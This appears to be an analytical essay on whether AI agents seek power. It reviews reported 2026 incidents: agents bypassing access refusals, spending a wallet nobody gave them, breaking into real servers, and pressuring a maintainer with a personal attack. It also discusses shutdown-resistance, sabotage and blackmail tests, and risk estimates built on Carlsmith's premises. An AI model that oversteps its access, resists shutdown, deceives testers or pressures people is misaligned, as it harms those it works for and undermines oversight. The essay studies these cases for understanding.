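OpenAI has since published other cases, 19 in all by mid-October. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, describes an agent that downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website after the site refused it access. Another paid for something it needed with a cryptocurrency wallet that nobody had given it. Both agents questioned in writing whether they were allowed to do this, then justified doing it. The second decided that the money was "effectively abandoned".

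These agents took what the job required and showed no sign of keeping anything for later. "Overzealous" describes them well. One incident sounds different, at least from the headline of Forlini (2026), *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*, which refers to an agent removing an "obligation to be subservient". But an agent can also remove a rule just to get a job done, and the phrase doesn't show whether that was the reason here.

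In *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that a model that gets around its restrictions to complete a task is already showing an early form of instrumental convergence, so zeal for the task and power-seeking are not mutually exclusive. That is correct, but the distinction still matters because only an agent that has come to value access would keep taking it after the task was done.

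The incident closest to dominance involved an agent in ordinary use. Lynch and colleagues report that a volunteer who maintains matplotlib, a popular program for drawing graphs, rejected code the agent had submitted. The agent then published a personal attack on him to pressure him into changing his mind. It was trying to make a particular person give way, as a chimpanzee does with a rival, although one attempt doesn't establish a lasting dominance relationship.

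Counting such cases together can mislead. Ciaran Martin, who founded Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that people have lumped together incidents with different causes. For example, OpenAI's agents found their own way out of isolation, whereas a testing error gave one of Meta's models internet access before it broke into another company's system. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is more useful than a count because it leaves out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour and grades each case separately for how far the agent overstepped and how much it deceived.

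### The case for role-play

Séb Krier of Google, whom Boudry cites with approval, thinks such behaviour reveals no stable properties of the models. He calls it "highly context-dependent" role-play in a passage quoted by Human Progress. In his account, a model tries to complete the task as it interprets the scenario, and some interpretations lead it to interfere with shutdown. On this view, nobody has found an objective that a model defends across contexts.

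Much of the evidence supports his view. Giving Claude a different name changed how often it committed sabotage, and one sentence about a game made GPT-4o less aggressive in the simulated struggle for energy. In a test that OpenAI built after the Hugging Face incident, running agents with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software could make them more than a hundred times less likely to break into computer systems. An animal's readiness to fight also depends on circumstances, but a change as small as a new name would be unlikely to stop a chimpanzee from competing for rank.

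Role-play explains the Hugging Face incident less well. At least one agent distinguished the exercise from the real company, writing that "we should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm". It waited, then continued after another agent gave it the go-ahead. The agents knew they were in an evaluation, and some may have treated everything they met as part of it. But the servers were real, so the break-in would have done the same damage even if the agents were role-playing.

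One reader at Human Progress argued that a model can resist being switched off in some contexts without a stable drive for self-preservation, and that such resistance is enough to refute the claim that models are always indifferent to shutdown. *Contrived evaluations are useful evaluations* likewise defends artificial tests because they show which situations lead to which actions.

Boudry argues that such behaviour only looks like deception, because its success has no effect on a deployed model's future copies. But this leaves out training. Bengio, whom Forlini quotes, points out that when a scoring program misses a cheat, it still rewards the model, which makes the cheat more likely next time. The model's later behaviour therefore depends on whether the deception worked, even though this isn't reproduction and no surviving individual benefits.

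The incident also weakens Boudry's argument that AI systems lack the unity to pursue goals of their own. The agents were many separate copies, and they left notes that let others continue their work. When engineers rebuilt the system that held the notes, without understanding what they were for, later agents set up a new place to leave them. The project continued after individual agents had stopped, much as Drexler's critics would expect if short-lived models pass on an objective along with their knowledge.

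### Models that suspect a test

A model's suspicions can distort a test. It may behave better than it otherwise would if it thinks developers are watching, or worse if it thinks it is in a game and takes the obstacle for part of the puzzle. Gemini 2.5 Pro behaved worse for this second reason in the shutdown experiment. In 33% of the runs in which it failed to comply, its reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown notice was part of the real challenge. The figure was 89% in the version that told it in advance to comply. This is a natural reading of the setting, since the maths was easy and the notice was the only surprising thing in it.

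In the sabotage scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro covertly sabotaged the work about as often in the 12 runs where it wrote that it might be in an evaluation (7 of 12) as in the 8 where it didn't (4 of 8). The comparison with other models, however, suggests that it was acting out a story for the testers, because it mentioned a possible evaluation in more runs than any other model and was the only one that covertly sabotaged the work more than once. Gemini's runs are too few to rule out a moderate effect of suspecting a test, and a model can suspect one without writing it down.

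Publishing a test creates another problem, because descriptions of it may enter later models' pretraining data. Kutasov and colleagues ran their experiments on models whose pretraining had ended before Anthropic described the blackmail scenario, but models trained since may have encountered it. If a newer model declines to blackmail the supervisor, it may be more trustworthy, or it may recognise the scenario and give the response testers hope to see.

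### What the results can and cannot separate

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, graded 19 studies of models available up to mid-2025. Three of the researchers independently judged whether each study measured what it claimed to measure, covered all aspects of it, and produced results that would hold outside the laboratory. None of the studies did well on the last of these. The researchers rated the evidence for self-preservation "weakly plausible", which describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability of the behaviour. The review favoured influential papers, which tend to report striking behaviour, so even this rating may be too high.

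The incidents of 2026 happened after that review and answer part of its complaint, because they occurred on real computers and were not staged. They are hard to reconcile with the claim that power-seeking needs selection pressures like those on animals. OpenAI believes that the agents' unauthorised communication grew out of training them to work together on shared tasks, so the group that broke into Hugging Face owed more to practice in teamwork than to competition. A defender of the claim can still argue that the models inherited an evolutionary history through human text. Zador and LeCun's narrower point, that models have no built-in drive to survive, has held up better. Gemini accepted its own deletion all 1,000 times it was tested with clear instructions.

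Some evidence supports the prediction that better planners will seek power more. In Palisade's test, the most capable models resisted shutdown most. OpenAI found that the agents behind the July incident used exceptionally large amounts of reasoning, and that some tried riskier strategies the longer they worked. But more reasoning also gives an agent more time to come across the other agents' notes, so planning may not be the whole explanation.

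Usefulness and learning are much harder to tell apart, because an agent that works out the value of a password will usually act the same as one that takes passwords from habit. The blackmail without a goal points towards learning, and Gemini's compliance once its work was done points towards usefulness, but these were different models in different situations. A reader of *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity* suggested a better experiment, in which a goal instilled by training replaces the user's maths task, to see whether the model resists shutdown without any instruction to finish something.

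Uuk and colleagues think realistic tests of the most dangerous behaviour may never be possible, because responsible researchers won't give a model real power to see how it uses it. Accidents may then be the best evidence available. METR had documented 44 incidents when The Decoder published *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, and it wants outside researchers to be allowed to run the models involved and examine their training data. They could then check whether the agents that kept collecting credentials for the group had previously been rewarded for something similar.

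## What each view implies for how likely power-seeking is

AI agents already seek some power. In tests they take credentials they don't need, and in July 2026 they broke into a real company's servers. It is much harder to judge whether AI systems will ever seek enough power to disempower people permanently, and estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe differ enormously. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) contrasts Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who puts the chance at 99%, with LeCun, who thinks it is effectively zero. Breaking the prediction into steps makes it easier to see how much the argument about evolution could change these estimates.

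### Carlsmith's six premises

In April 2021, Carlsmith estimated the chance that power-seeking AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, meaning an event that drastically reduces how good humanity's future could be. He gave each of six premises a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true, so multiplying them gives the chance that all six are true:

| Premise | Probability | Running total |
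|---|---|---|
| People can build, at an affordable price, highly capable systems that make plans and understand what power would do for them | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build such systems | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
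| This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5%. In May 2022 he raised the estimate to more than 10%, without giving new figures for the individual premises. AI progress since 2021 has made the first two premises much more likely. If both were certain and the other four probabilities stayed the same, the overall probability would be about 10%.

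The running total also distinguishes power-seeking that causes a trillion dollars of damage from power-seeking that disempowers humanity. A trillion dollars is roughly the damage from six Hurricane Katrinas, and on Carlsmith's numbers, most cases that reach this level stop short of disempowerment. A system that seeks power may fail to get it, because it needs computers, money and often human labour, and people will be trying to stop it. But many systems could leave people without control even while competing with one another, with no single system ruling the world. Humans have this kind of power over chimpanzees, though no single human rules them.

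Carlsmith was least sure about how hard it is to build systems that don't seek power. Developers don't directly control the objectives a system learns, but ordinary testing should reveal many problems, and a system needs a fairly specific combination of goals and abilities to deceive its testers.

Carlsmith also expected "warning shots", smaller failures that would alert people before one that did a trillion dollars of damage. The break-in at Hugging Face fits that description. But warnings reduce the risk only if people respond to them, and Carlsmith thought they might become rarer as systems got better at predicting what people would notice.

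All these estimates are unstable. When Carlsmith tried low and high guesses for the premises, the total ranged from about 1% to 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% with his mood. He also noted that most people he discussed the subject with were already worried about it. The breakdown is more useful than the total because it shows which premise an argument affects.

### How the views change the total

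The argument of Zador, LeCun and Pinker mainly affects the premise about difficulty. If systems without an evolutionary history are easy to keep from seeking power, that premise might fall from 40% to 10%. The total would then be 0.65 × 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95, or about 1.3%. The table does the same for three other views. The changed probabilities illustrate the structure and are not estimates:

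| View | Premise it affects | Change | New total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI has no evolved drive for power | Difficulty of building systems that don't seek power | 40% to 10% | 1.3% |
| Teams of limited models can do the work (Drexler) | Incentives to build planning agents | 80% to 40% | 2.6% |
| Agents may want some power without wanting total power (Thorstad) | Growth from serious damage to disempowerment | 40% to 10% | 1.3% |
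| Competition favours careless deployment (Hendrycks) | Damage of more than $1 trillion | 65% to 90% | 7.1% |

The first row gives the evolutionary argument too much weight. That argument would cut the premise's probability from 40% to 10% only if most of the 40% came from a fear of evolved drives, and none of it did. Thorstad, a sceptic, points out that the leading arguments for this premise and for the one about damage rely on instrumental convergence. Lowering those probabilities requires showing that power is less useful to AI systems than it seems, or that developers can train them not to pursue it.

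The comparison with evolution gives some support to the second possibility. Nobody was trying to stop animals from seeking power as they evolved, whereas developers can penalise power-seeking in AI whenever they see it. Carlsmith takes this version of the objection seriously and thinks strong selection against visible power-seeking may do much to prevent it. However, this is a claim about how well training works, and it could be true even of a system that had evolved.

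Carlsmith's six premises don't clearly cover learned habits. An agent that collects passwords because doing so used to earn reward might not plan well enough to fall under the first premise. Carlsmith treats his total as a lower bound partly because systems outside his definition might also seek power, and he would add a percentage point or two for all such omissions.

### Four routes to power-seeking

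A system could come to seek power through an evolved drive, planning, habits learned in training, or blind selection among systems that copy themselves. Ruling out an evolved drive doesn't change how likely the others are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance is 5% for an evolved drive, 20% for planning, 20% for learned habits and 5% for blind selection, and that the four are independent. The chance of at least one is then 1 − 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.95, or about 42%. Without the evolved drive, it is still about 39%. The argument that AI systems lack an evolved drive for power should therefore greatly reassure only someone who thought such a drive was the main danger.

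The routes aren't really independent. An agent that habitually reserves spare computers, for example, would already have somewhere to run copies of itself. Each route does depend on different conditions, though:

| Route | More likely if | Less likely if |
|---|---|---|
| A drive like an animal's | Developers train agents against one another and copy the winners | No agent in training gains from another's loss |
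| Planning | Goals last for months and cover events in the wider world | Goals end with a short task |
| Learned habits | Post-training rewards finished work however the agent got it done | Post-training rewards using no more access than the job needs |
| Blind selection | Systems start their own copies and pay for their own computers | People decide which copies run |

Short-term goals make power less useful to an AI, but they give less protection when power is easy to get. Carlsmith observes that few people would devote their lives to starting a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. Similarly, an agent that finds an unguarded password could gain power with little effort.

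Carlsmith cites the "league" of rival programs used to train AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft, as an example of competitive training that resembles evolution. As with AlphaZero, such training needn't lead to power-seeking outside the game.

AI systems that escaped and copied themselves would be hard to remove, but copying alone wouldn't make them more capable, and training a better version could take more computing power than training the original did. Selection might therefore act mostly on things that take little computing power to change, such as an agent's instructions and notes, unless the systems gained control of large data centres.

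Post-training could weaken learned habits, but punishing every action that gains power may only teach an agent to hide those habits. Turner adds on the blog TurnTrout that people often want an agent to gain power temporarily on their behalf. Turner suggests looking for feedback that treats an agent seeking power for itself differently from one seeking it for the assigned task, perhaps by basing rewards on activity inside the network. If this worked, developers could weaken the unwanted motive without making the agent less useful.

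### What current estimates rest on

The estimates that fit these routes most closely come from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, written in late 2025, Hubinger divided the risk from motives that training instils by accident into three parts:

- Pretraining alone produces a dangerous model: 1–5%, down from 5–10% in early 2024. Hubinger expected training on prediction to produce a predictor without goals of its own, and much larger models have borne this out.
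- Reinforcement learning brings out a harmful persona: 10–15%, a figure from early 2024. So far such personas have been easy to spot. Hubinger expects more capable models to imitate what they think a real superintelligence would do instead of the machines in fiction, and to hide their intentions better.
- Reinforcement learning on long tasks produces agents with their own long-term goals: 20–25%, also from early 2024. Hubinger still considers this the most worrying possibility.

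These figures are chances of a catastrophic problem, and adding them would overstate the total because more than one problem could occur. The second is for a version of the learned-habits route, and the third is for a route that combines learning with planning. Hubinger's example of the third is training a model to run a business for a long time, which would directly reward gathering resources and influence. Hubinger thinks most agents with long-term goals would then pretend to share their developers' aims so that training wouldn't change their own goals. Little training of this kind had happened by late 2025. None of the three figures depends on an evolved drive.

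In September 2026 Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he added that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. GDN Online reports that he called the risk from existing models low and did not explain how later ones might kill everyone. He worries that AI may soon develop and improve itself.

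Other well-known estimates are harder to connect to a route. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel-winning AI pioneer, puts the chance of "doom" at 10–20%, and Elon Musk puts it at up to 20%. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, sees a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". Axios explains that "doom" can also mean people using AI to make biological weapons or cripple infrastructure, which requires no power-seeking by the AI. Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board that month, more specifically expects people to lose control permanently if they build superintelligence without more robust alignment, and thinks most people could then die. He gave no overall probability with this conditional prediction.

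Amodei's 25% doesn't mean he accepts the usual argument from planning. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he objects that people who think AI will inevitably destroy humanity mistake "a vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" for proof. He thinks people who don't build AI every day underestimate how often neat stories about its behaviour turn out to be wrong. This is a good reason to avoid estimates near 99% but a weaker reason to choose one near zero, since a neat story about why AI will be harmless could also be wrong.

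*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists LeCun's estimate of less than 0.01% next to a scenario called "We Just Won't Build Unfriendly AI". That scenario describes a choice by developers, which fits his recent emphasis on guardrails, and it doesn't depend on whether intelligence can produce a desire for power without evolution. An estimate that low would be justified only if almost every developer, including the careless ones, made that choice.

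Surveys give lower figures than Hubinger does, but they also combine different causes. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers gave a median chance of 5% that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 16.2%, so a minority must have given much higher numbers. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the average estimate of the chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 was 5% in March 2026, and AI accounted for about 3 percentage points of that.

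In May and June 2026, a panel of AI experts considered a catastrophe caused by AI that kills more than 10% of the world's people within five years. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives their median answers for two scenarios:

| By the end of | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

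Forecasters on both sides agreed that rapid progress would leave governments and society less time to adapt. Some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective laws before so many people died. These reasons are about whether people can correct a failure, whatever caused it, so they matter most for Carlsmith's step from serious damage to disempowerment.

Field's survey of 111 AI experts covered motives more directly. 51% expected drives for self-preservation and control to emerge spontaneously in sufficiently advanced AI, while 37% expected future systems to be tools without goals of their own. 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence, the main argument for such drives, or knew only the name. (The survey's abstract gives the share who had heard of it as only 21%, which doesn't fit the detailed results.) Only about one in ten of the people invited took part, so the percentages may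 not represent AI experts in general.

On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), safety researchers averaged 3.71 on the claim that such drives will emerge, and other academics averaged 3.35. On the claim that people can always turn off AI systems that behave badly, safety researchers averaged 1.29 and other academics 2.93. Only about ten safety researchers took part, but the results suggest that the two groups disagree more about whether people could turn AI off than about whether it will develop a drive for power.
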